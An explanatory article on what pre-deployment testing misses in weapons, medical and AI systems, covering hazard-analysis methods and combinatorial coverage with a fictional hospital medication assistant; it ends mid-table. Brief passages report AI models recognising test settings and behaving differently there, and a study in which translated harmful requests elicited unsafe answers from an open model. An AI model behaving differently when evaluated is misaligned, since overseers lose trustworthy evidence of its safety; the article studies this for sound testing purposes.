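# Gaps in testing before deployment: finding what limited budgets and headline measures leave untested in safety-critical systems, including AI

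## What testing before deployment covers and what it misses

Testing before deployment means trying out a new system before people depend on it, to learn whether it does its job and how it fails. Aircraft makers, armed forces, software companies and AI developers all do it, and all release systems after testing only a small part of what those systems will meet in use. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the ideal progression, in which engineers test a technology in the laboratory, then the components and groups of components, then the complete system, and finally give it to customers for a trial. Each stage takes money and time, so each leaves something untested. The important questions are which omissions are dangerous and whether the people who approve the release know about them.

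### Basic terms

The system under test is the exact configuration of hardware, software, people and supporting services to which a test result applies. If a garage fits different tyres after a brake test, the recorded stopping distance no longer applies to the car. A subsystem is a part that engineers can build and test separately, such as the brakes. An interface is a point where two subsystems exchange data, commands, power or force, such as the cable that carries wheel speed to the anti-lock controller. A failure mode is a particular way a component or system can fail. Brakes can fail to grip, grip on one side only, or grip when nobody has pressed the pedal, and engineers who test for one of these may learn nothing about the others.

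Operating conditions are the environments, users, loads and threats that the system will meet in use. Coverage is the share of a stated list (of components, conditions, combinations or failure modes) that the tests have exercised. A team that has run all 200 tests in its plan has complete coverage of the plan, even if the plan omits icy roads. A coverage gap is either a listed item that no test has exercised or an item that should be on the list but isn't. Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing, including the risk from everything that nobody tested.

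A developer tests whether a system meets its specification, while a user needs to know whether it works in practice. US weapons programmes draw this distinction most formally, by separating developmental from operational testing. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the aim of developmental testing as ensuring that a system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing measures whether the system is effective and suitable when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Contractors and laboratories do much of the developmental work. Separate military organisations that represent the units that will use the weapon run the operational tests, and GAO notes that they report to Congress as well as to the department. Passing one kind of test does not replace passing the other, since a radio can meet every figure in its contract and still be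 useless to a soldier wearing gloves. The commercial firms that GAO visited generally did not distinguish between the two kinds of testing, but both questions apply to any product.

### Three shortfalls that look alike

A system can pass its tests and then fail in use because the testers never tried a condition, tried it too few times, or used a test that did not resemble real use. Each problem needs a different fix, but people often describe all three as "not enough testing", which obscures the difference.

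A family buys a used car in July for a winter trip over the mountains. If they never start it below freezing, cold starting is a condition never tried, and they don't know whether the car can do it. If they start it on one frosty morning and it runs, they have still tried the condition too few times, because a battery that fails on one cold morning in five will pass a single trial four times out of five. If one of them drives it alone up a steep hill every day for a month, but the trip will involve five people and a loaded roof rack, the climbs are an unrepresentative test, meaning that the system or conditions tested differ from those of real use in a way that matters.

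Repetition helps with the battery but not with a cold start that nobody has attempted. With the empty car it can do harm, because each further climb adds confidence in a result that does not carry over to a loaded car. The line between the last two problems is blurred, since one could also say that nobody tried the car with a full load. In practice, though, a careful reader can see from the record that a condition was never tried, while an unrepresentative test is harder to notice because it is recorded as a pass.

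Even a large number of tests can miss a system's limitations. According to GAO, the Navy's programme for the SLAM-ER, an air-launched missile for precision strikes on land targets, followed a disciplined process and ran over 6,000 tests. But its system-level tests used unrealistic conditions, which masked some of the missile's limitations. These limitations contributed to the missile's failure when the customer tested it in realistic conditions.

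### How the gaps arise

Tests of a complete system come near the end of development, so if earlier work runs late and the delivery date does not move, there is less time for testing. On the weapon programmes it reviewed, GAO found that the time and money for testing were typically "more a by-product than a centerpiece" of the development estimate. The managers of the Army's THAAD, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, dropped basic ground and subsystem tests to meet an early deadline and relied on flight tests to discover whether the design worked. Many components flew without any ground test, including the seeker, which finds and tracks the target. Eight flight tests in a row failed, several of them because of problems that ground testing could have revealed. The Army had planned to develop an initial version in just under five years, but it took more than eight.

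Something similar happened with DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft. Its contractor justified skipping various subsystem tests by pointing to its extensive use of off-the-shelf parts. Testers asked for tests of how those parts worked together, but schedule pressure prevented them. The aircraft crashed on its second flight. The investigating board wrote that "the overriding driver repeatedly appeared to be schedule and budget". The Pentagon then paid to redesign and retest the aircraft, at double the original estimate, which suggests that the earlier limit was more a choice about timing than a real ceiling on funds.

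GAO studied only four programmes in detail, so these cases explain a mechanism but don't establish how common it is. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) still describes programmes that start with optimistic assumptions about their test performance, then face delays and cost growth when tests reveal deficiencies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the Air Force decided in April to begin producing its T-7 training jet, although it will not finish most of the developmental testing until April 2028. Other optimistic assumptions are less visible. The planners of the F-22 fighter's electronics tests assumed a software error rate of 15 per cent, although two earlier aircraft had shown rates of 60 and 100 per cent, so their schedule had no slack for the errors that experience predicted.

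Range safety, security, cost and logistics all constrain live tests, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources* from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. Some of the equipment needed for realistic tests does not exist. For example, DOT&E says the Navy needs a mobile target that can accurately represent a diesel-electric submarine. Until the Navy has one, firing more torpedoes at a poor substitute will not fill this gap in testing. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) accepts that comprehensive operational tests at every stage of development are impractical. It would reserve them for major upgrades and major new capabilities, with component and developmental tests in between.

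The evidence suggests that realistic testing is affordable. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight of operational testing had caused only limited increases in programme cost and schedule. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, an article by an advocacy group, quotes GAO's finding that operational testing makes up a relatively small part of total programme cost. A realistic test may cost far more than a laboratory test but still cost little compared with the whole programme. The difficulty is probably timing, because realistic tests have to be paid for when most of the development money has been spent.

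Incentives also create gaps in testing. A headline measure is the figure, or one of the few figures, that people use to plan, report and judge a test programme, such as a count of successful intercepts or an average score. In the weapon programmes that GAO examined, test results tended to become "scorecards" used to decide whether a programme received its next instalment of money. A manager could lose funding by failing a difficult test, but could keep quoting projected performance by postponing it. Managers therefore had reason to favour and fund demonstrations that showed progress over tests against firm criteria. The test plan for the SLAM-ER missile did not cover the resolution of serious problems known from its predecessor, and the programme manager disregarded testers' repeated requests to investigate them.

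Testers can make this worse. One programme manager told GAO that testers insisted on testing against requirements the customer had already backed away from, because the regulations supported them. GAO calls this hollow testing, which satisfies the rule that a test must take place but adds no knowledge. The chemical company DuPont, by contrast, had redefined a failed test as one that produces no useful information, whatever happens to the product. GAO chose its commercial firms for their good records, so the comparison cannot prove that attitudes like DuPont's cause success, but it shows that a large organisation can work this way.

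### AI evaluations, and the difference between a model and a product

In its simplest form, a pre-deployment AI evaluation is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives an AI model before release, and a rule for scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The evaluator identifies the decision the result should inform, defines the ability to be measured, selects tasks that measure it, and fixes the wording of the prompts and the model's settings. The evaluator then runs each task, preferably several times because the same prompt can produce different answers, and a program or a second language model scores the answers. Other forms of evaluation include red teaming,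 in which people attack the system to find weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

Automated evaluations appeal for the same reasons that laboratory tests appealed to weapons managers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that automating can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. Commercial pressure also affects the schedule. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in an international review of AI safety that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to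 a less cautious competitor.

That review also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system, which is what customers use, combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, content filters or a connection to a database. A score from testing a model applies to the configuration that the evaluator ran. That configuration can vary even before anyone builds a product on the model, because different hosting companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and the evaluator may have switched the safeguards off.

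The product then adds its own instructions, data, permissions and users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which developers adjusted language models to sound warmer, as a product team might well do. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. A separate study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks.

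Testing the finished product with a script also leaves its risk in real use uncertain. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) tested chatbot applications first with a short fixed list of prompts and then with people carrying out realistic tasks, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. Based on expert annotators' labels, a travel planner scored 0.72 with the fixed prompts and 3.06 with people, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.56. The lists had only five and eight prompts, and the annotators' questions varied somewhat between the two kinds of test, so the sizes of these differences mean little. Their directions are more informative: the score rose for one application and fell for the other, which rules out a simple correction from scripted results to real ones.

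Tests of AI models can also be unrepresentative because a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. A test result may therefore not carry over to real use, even if the evaluator matches the task, prompt and settings.

### An invented example: the hospital medication assistant

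The following system is fictional, and so are all its numbers. A hospital plans to introduce an AI assistant that handles medication orders. A doctor or nurse types a request in ordinary words, such as a question about a patient's current drugs or an instruction to raise the evening dose. The assistant has five components:

- a language model, which interprets the request and drafts the order;
- a patient-record link, which fetches the patient's weight, allergies and current drugs, and writes changes back;
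- a dose checker, which compares the drafted dose with safe limits;
- a permission service, which determines whether this member of staff may make this change;
- a pharmacist approval screen, on which a pharmacist accepts or rejects the order.

Each component is a subsystem because the supplier can test it separately, and orders and patient data pass between components through interfaces. One possible failure mode at an interface is that the language model writes a dose in milligrams per day and the dose checker reads it as milligrams per dose. The system under test includes the pharmacist, who may check an order less carefully at the end of a night shift than at noon.

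The hospital expects six factors to affect how well the assistant works.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | English, Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin | 4 |
| Ward type | general, intensive care, children's | 3 |
| Order type | read an order, change an order, create a new order | 3 |
| Conversation length | short, medium, long | 3 |
| Version of the safety filter on the language model | old, new | 2 |
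| Second AI agent editing the same record | no, yes | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations. One of them is a request in Arabic to change an order on a children's ward, late in a long conversation, under the new filter, while a second agent edits the same record. A supplier could run thousands of trials and report a high average without testing that situation, especially if most of the trials were short requests in English. Testing each combination once would not be a full test either, since patients, drugs and wording vary within each one. The table also covers only the conditions that somebody listed. It has no row for the hour of the day or for a network failure halfway through an order, so a team could cover all 432 combinations without testing the effect of either.

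## Listing what should be tested

A team can only find out what its tests have missed if it has a list of what they should have covered. Making the list is cheap compared with testing, because it takes people and documents but no working system. The work goes in this order:

1. Draw the system boundary. Decide which hardware, software, people and services belong to the system under test, and name the outside services it depends on.
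2. List the components inside the boundary, with the job and version of each.
3. Mark every interface in a matrix with the components along both edges.
4. List the failure modes of each component and interface, and the operating conditions.
5. Link each item to a test, and each test to its result.

Any item that still has no test after the fifth step is a coverage gap, and the team has found it without running anything.

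### The matrix and the trace

The hospital medication assistant has five components, which form 10 possible pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2, because 5 × 4 counts each pair twice). The matrix records what each pair exchanges.

| | Record link | Dose checker | Permission service | Approval screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | patient's details | drafted dose | request for permission | drafted order |
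| **Record link** | | weight, current drugs | permission to write | approved order |
| **Dose checker** | | | none | warnings |
| **Permission service** | | | | pharmacist's authority |

Nine of the ten pairs exchange something. For the dose checker and the permission service, the team writes "none", because a blank cell could also mean that nobody looked. A reviewer can then challenge the entry. For instance, if the hospital lets only senior doctors exceed the normal dose limit, the dose checker needs to know who is asking, and the design lacks an interface between the two. Each pair that exchanges something needs several tests, since a message can arrive late, twice, in the wrong units or with another patient's details. The matrix does not cover combinations of operating conditions, which need a separate method.

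The team then traces each item to a test and a result. Four invented rows show what can turn up.

| Item | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dose reaches the checker in the right units | 60 orders in mixed units | passed |
| Checker receives the patient's latest weight | none | gap |
| Permission service does not answer | written but never run | gap |
| Assistant works late in a long conversation | 50 long conversations, old safety filter | passed, but the hospital will use the new filter |

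The pass in the last row comes from an unrepresentative test. Tracing tests back to items also helps identify tests that match no item, which are obvious candidates for cutting when money is short.

### Working up from the parts

Listing the failure modes is the hard step, and engineers have several methods for it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts split the system into components, write down what each one is for, ask how it could fail to do that, and trace each failure to its causes and its effect on the whole system. They then score the failures and choose remedies.

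In the medication assistant, the record link must supply the patient's weight. One failure mode is that it passes on a weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms. The cause might be a record transferred from another hospital, and the effect is that the dose checker allows about 2.2 times the proper dose. Going through every part this way can reveal harms that nobody had in mind at the start. But FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*.

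### Working down from the accident

Fault tree analysis deals with causes that act together. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. Analysts name an accident, ask which events could produce it, join those events with "and" or "or", and repeat the question for each event until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. They then work out the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that cause the accident.

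Suppose an overdose reaches a patient only if the language model drafts too high a dose, the dose checker passes it and the pharmacist approves it (P). The draft may be too high because the model miscalculates (M) or because the recorded weight is wrong (W). The checker may pass it because the checker is out of service (C) or because it uses the same wrong weight (W). So:

overdose = (M or W) and (C or W) and P = (W and P) or (M and C and P)

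The minimal cut sets are {W, P} and {M, C, P}. One wrong weight defeats two of the design's three apparent safeguards and leaves only the pharmacist. So one useful test is to put a wrong weight in the record and see how often pharmacists notice. A fault tree starts from a chosen accident, so it can explain only accidents that somebody has already thought of.

### Looking for unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, human or machine, acts on a process and receives feedback about it, and a badly chosen action can cause an accident even if every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the analysis into four steps.

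Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applies STPA to a form of radiotherapy, lists harm to the patient as a loss, and treating the wrong patient or giving the wrong dose as hazards. Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what feedback they receive. They then check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. For the medication assistant, one control action is suspending a blood-thinning drug before an operation.

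| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The drug continues and the patient bleeds during surgery |
| Provided when it is unsafe | The assistant suspends the drug for a patient who is not having surgery, and a clot forms |
| Provided too early, too late or in the wrong order | The suspension arrives after the nurse has given the last dose before surgery |
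| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The suspension stays in force after recovery |

In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two broad categories. In the first, the controller issues an unsafe command, perhaps because its information is out of date. In the second, the command is sound but the process does not receive it or carry it out properly, as when the assistant suspends the drug on time but a nurse still works from a chart printed that morning.

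Analysts looking only for broken parts can easily miss hazards that arise when every component meets its specification. For example, a patient takes 2 grams a day of a painkiller with a daily limit of 4 grams, and two doctors separately ask the assistant to add 1.5 grams a day each. The dose checker compares each request with the current record, finds a total of 3.5 grams and passes it. The pharmacist approves both orders, the record link writes both, and the patient is due to receive 5 grams a day. In STPA terms, the approval became unsafe because the record had changed since the check. A test for this hazard would need two orders waiting for approval at once.

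*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a real example in which no one was injured. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Ferries move the parked cars they carry, so the devices disabled the rental cars as designed, and drivers could not drive them off the ferry.

Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA while a system is still a concept. FMEA needs a list of parts, so it has to start later. STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity, as Sulaman and colleagues point out, so a team with a limited budget must add one.

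### What the methods find in practice

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers have had more mixed results.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher did the STPA, and another, who had not reviewed its results, did the FMEA from the same documents. The two analyses took about the same amount of time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched STPA hazards and eight did not. The paper reports nine hazards found only by STPA, but its table of matches shows 11, because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA ones.

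On either count, each method missed much of what the other found. Only the STPA list included unwanted braking caused by a false signal, and only the FMEA list included an attacker posing as a sensor. Neither list included any hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input. With one analyst per method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person, but STPA missed eight hazards that FMEA found, which contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything FMEA finds.

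Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment used a larger but less experienced group of 21 students. They divided the students into three groups, and each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning. STPA accounted for 44 per cent of the software safety requirements that the students listed, FMEA for 33 per cent and fault trees for 23 per cent. These percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the combined output and do not measure how much of a complete list each method found. STPA was the slowest, taking an average of 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA.

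A study of a medication service suggests that even a careful list will be incomplete. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) gave two matched teams of five the same map of a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One team spent about six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured "what if?" discussion and listed 61. Less than half of each list appeared on the other, and the lists overlapped little with the risks the service already knew of from incident investigations and staff interviews.

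No one has a complete list of hazards to check these attempts against. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing an analysis with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime, but says that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics with 22 relevant reported incidents from the previous three years. The teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. The STPA question about an action "not provided" ought to bring up an omitted dose, although nobody in that study tried it.

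It is therefore sensible to use at least two methods and then check the result against incident records. Some practitioners already combine methods. Of the 11 radiotherapy studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* that used fault trees, nine also used FMEA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using STPA to cross-check developers' existing safety arguments, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find similar causes.

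### Why multiplied scores can rank risks wrongly

To prioritize a long list of failures, FMEA teams commonly score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Hospitals still use this method. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, for example, applies it to the handling of tissue samples during surgery.

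If the medication team gives a tenfold overdose scores of 10, 2 and 4, and a misspelt ward name 3, 9 and 3, the products are 80 and 81, so the misspelling ranks above the overdose. This ranking is faulty because multiplying the scores treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, when the scale only establishes that it is worse.

Shebl and colleagues show that multiplying the scores can produce erratic rankings. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has a product of 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. If the team raises both severities by one point, the products become 256 and 216, and the failure with severity 4 ranks above the one with severity 9. In the collision-avoidance study, which used scales from 1 to 5, the attacker posing as a sensor had the maximum severity but a product of only 15, below the 18 for a faulty warning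 display.

The scores may also be inaccurate. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between how often the hospital teams expected failures and how often staff reported them, though staff may not report every failure. It is safer to keep the three scores in separate columns and to require a test for every failure of the highest severity, however rare the team thinks it is.

### How lists go wrong

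Teams often leave services that several components share, and parts that come from a supplier, out of the list. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's system for clearing smoke. A matrix with rows for the battery and the smoke system, but none for their shared power supply, would not include that failure.

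The medication assistant depends on a login service and the hospital network, neither of which is among its five components. Adding them makes seven rows and 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs, more than double the original ten. If an outside company supplies the language model, the company may update it after the hospital's tests, so the model's row needs a version number and the supplier's own test records, or a note that the supplier refused to provide them.

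Lists also go wrong when a team starts from the tests it already has, because the list then only copies the test plan. If the supplier has 2,000 exam-style questions about drugs, the list will include "drug knowledge" but may omit "pharmacist approves without reading at the end of a night shift", since no test for that exists. The team can avoid this by writing the list first, preferably with people who did not write the tests, and by being suspicious if every item in the first draft already has a test.

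A list may also be written for a different population from the one that will use the system. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this mismatch the threat-model coverage gap. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a safety test considers. Gaikwad argues that automated attack programs search a fixed list of harms faster than people do, but cannot identify harms missing from it.

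Gaikwad supports his case partly with precedents. US drug regulators kept women who could have children out of most early trials from 1977 to 1993. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. These cases show that sound measurements on one group can mislead about another. Gaikwad chose them because they fit his argument, so they can't show how often this happens.

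Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an AI model that anyone can download. He took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and had a second model label the answers safe or unsafe. None of the 75 English requests drew an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 translated requests did (9.3 per cent). He calculates that if the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance with a probability of 0.0013.

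That figure treats the 375 requests as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five translations. The difference probably remains after correcting for this. Even if the same seven requests had produced all 35 unsafe answers, a result of seven out of 75 against none would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The labels are a bigger worry, because no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the 24 per cent rate in one Yoruba subset, and a labelling model that is poor at Yoruba could err in either direction. Gaikwad regards his figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references, but that claim is hard to support with unchecked labels.

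The experiment also supports only part of the argument. Translating an English list tests the same harms in new languages, so it can reveal a missing operating condition but not a missing kind of harm. For the wider claim, Gaikwad relies on other work, including UbuntuGuard, a test built from queries by 155 African experts. UbuntuGuard found that English-centred tests overstate safety in other languages. Gaikwad also cites a report of up to 195 per cent more safety failures outside English, but that figure compares long conversations in other languages with single exchanges in English, so it mixes the effects of language and conversation length.

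The evidence is strong enough to justify a cheap precaution for the hospital, which is to test the assistant with requests in Arabic. Translating the English test requests would check whether the assistant handles the same requests in Arabic. Asking Arabic-speaking nurses to write requests as they would on a shift could also reveal abbreviations, drug names and mistakes that nobody had put on the list.

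## Measuring which combinations have been tested

A list of conditions lets a team check that it has tried each one, but some failures appear only when two or more conditions occur together. The medication assistant might handle Arabic and long conversations separately, yet fail in a long conversation in Arabic. Testing every combination is rarely possible. A device with 20 settings of 10 values each has 10²⁰ combinations, and most budgets cover a few hundred tests. Testers therefore need to know how many conditions a failure usually requires and which combinations their tests already include.

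### How many conditions a failure needs

Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* examined US recalls of medical devices for software faults between 1983 and 1997. One ventilator could fail when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. A tester who tried 0 metres with a flow of 5 litres a minute, and then 500 metres with a flow of 1 litre a minute, would have tested each condition but not the two together, and so would have missed the failure. The most complicated failure in the recalls, in a drug pump, needed four conditions: the patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's time, and the battery was charged.

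In 1999, NIST researchers began counting how many conditions it took to trigger each software failure. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) presents the NIST results alongside those of other researchers. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger by setting at most the stated number of factors.

| Software | Failures studied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
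|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 194 bug reports | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 171 bug reports | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 329 error reports | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | faults in products in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | errors planted by researchers | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

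In every row, one or two factors account for more than half of the failures, and each additional factor generally accounts for fewer. No failure required more than six factors. Testing all pairs of values would still have missed 3 per cent of the medical-device failures and 47 per cent of the planted errors. Kuhn and colleagues also counted 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. A single condition triggered 93 per cent of them, and none required more than three.

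How programmers write decisions may partly explain this pattern. Among 7,685 branching expressions in avionics software, 74 per cent depended on one variable and 94 per cent on at most two. The NASA database failures were distributed similarly. Failures in the browser, server, network-security and collision-avoidance software tended to need more conditions than a single expression contains, perhaps because a program can reach a fault through several simple decisions in a row. For example, the ventilator code sketched in Kuhn's slides, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, has a check for flow inside a check for altitude.

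### How far the failure data generalise

The table can include only failures that somebody noticed, reproduced and described. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), who classified the browser and server bugs in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, warn that people may have been finding the easier ones. A failure that needs eight conditions might occur once in several years and never produce a usable report. Six is therefore the highest number of conditions among known failures, but unreported failures may need more.

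The counts are also rough. Only 109 of 342 medical recalls had enough detail to be classified. Web server failure reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered, which would make failures look more complicated than they were.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that the recalled medical devices had simpler failures than the browser and server, which were still in development, although one might expect testing to have removed simple faults before the devices went on sale. Kuhn's slides suggest that the number of users matters, because a medical device may have hundreds of users while internet software has hundreds of millions, who together try far more combinations. If so, a new hospital product could still contain many simple faults when it is released.

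Results can also differ within one product. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe tests of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Tests covering all pairs found over 80 per cent of the faults in two categories of planning error but only about half of the engine and interface faults.

None of these data sets contains failures of language models. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* recommends testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations for very strong assurance, but acknowledges that no method guarantees finding every defect. There is little reason to extend that advice to a language model, because the model does not reach its answers through a series of simple written decisions. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, describes its method as assuming that most failures result from only a few factors. Testing pairs is a sensible start for the medication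 assistant, but the hospital does not know what share of failures this would reveal.

### Calculating coverage

A 2-way combination, or pair, consists of particular values of two factors, such as Arabic with a long conversation. The same idea extends to t factors for any number t, and the basic measure is:

t-way coverage = (different t-way combinations that appear in the tests) ÷ (all possible t-way combinations)

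If there are n factors with v values each, the number of possible combinations of values for t factors is C(n,t) × vᵗ, where C(n,t) = n! ÷ (t!(n − t)!) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. If the factors have different numbers of values, testers multiply the numbers of values within each group of t factors and add up the products.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, gives an example with four factors, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1, and the four tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The factors form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations in total. The tests cover 19 of them, a 2-way coverage of 79 per cent. The five missing combinations are a=1 with b=1, a=1 with c=1, a=1 with d=0, b=0 with c=1, and b=1 with c=0.

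A stricter measure counts a pair of factors only if the tests include every combination of their values. In the example, only b with d and c with d qualify, which gives two out of six, or 33 per cent. Both figures describe the same four tests, so a coverage percentage means little without knowing which measure was used.

A team can measure which combinations its existing tests cover without running them again. It writes each test as a row and each factor as a column, groups continuous quantities such as weight into ranges, and excludes combinations that cannot occur. It then lists the pairs of values found in every two columns and compares them with the full list of possible pairs. NIST offers a free program that does the counting. In Kuhn's slides, adding the tests 1101, 1011 and 1010 to the original four covers the five missing pairs, bringing the total to seven. A team starting from scratch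 would need only five tests (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110), but it would lose whatever else the original tests were for.

NIST's researchers first used these measures on spacecraft software. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that engineers had written 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables, using careful analysis and judgement but no plan for covering combinations. The tests covered every pair of values for 82 per cent of the 2-way combinations of variables, and at least three-quarters of the pairs for about 98 per cent. There are 3,321 such combinations, so roughly 600 had at least one pair of values that no test had tried. Engineers could probably have filled many of these gaps with few extra tests, since one new test can cover many missing pairs.

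Experienced engineers at the train maker Bombardier Transportation left wider gaps in the tests they wrote by hand. On average, these tests covered 78.6 per cent of 2-way combinations, 57 per cent of 3-way and 40.2 per cent of 4-way, according to an analysis reported in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021).

*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the untested share of combinations to help estimate residual risk. This share is useful for raising further questions, but it is a poor estimate by itself because it weights every combination equally. An untested pair that could cause an overdose every night counts the same as one that could misprint a label once a year.

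### Twelve tests for the medication assistant

The assistant's six factors have 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 values. Multiplying the numbers of values for every two factors and adding the 15 products gives 119 pairs of values. The same calculation for every three factors gives 439 triples.

One natural plan is to start from a baseline, such as a short English request to read an order on a general ward, with the old filter and no second agent, and then change one factor at a time. This takes 12 tests: the baseline and 11 variations (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1). The baseline covers 15 pairs and each variation adds five, for a total of 70, or 59 per cent of the 119. The plan never combines two departures from the baseline, so it never tests Arabic in a long conversation. Its coverage is zero by the stricter measure, because it does not test every combination for any pair of factors.

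Twelve better-chosen tests include all 119 pairs. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every t-way combination at least once. In the codes below, each digit stands for one factor's value, with values numbered from 0 in the order the factor table lists them.

| Code | Language | Ward | Order | Conversation | Filter | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000010 | English | general | read | short | new | no |
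| 011101 | English | intensive care | change | medium | old | yes |
| 022200 | English | children's | create | long | old | no |
| 101200 | Spanish | general | change | long | old | no |
| 112010 | Spanish | intensive care | create | short | new | no |
| 120101 | Spanish | children's | read | medium | old | yes |
| 202110 | Arabic | general | create | medium | new | no |
| 210211 | Arabic | intensive care | read | long | new | yes |
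| 221001 | Arabic | children's | change | short | old | yes |
| 300001 | Mandarin | general | read | short | old | yes |
| 311110 | Mandarin | intensive care | change | medium | new | no |
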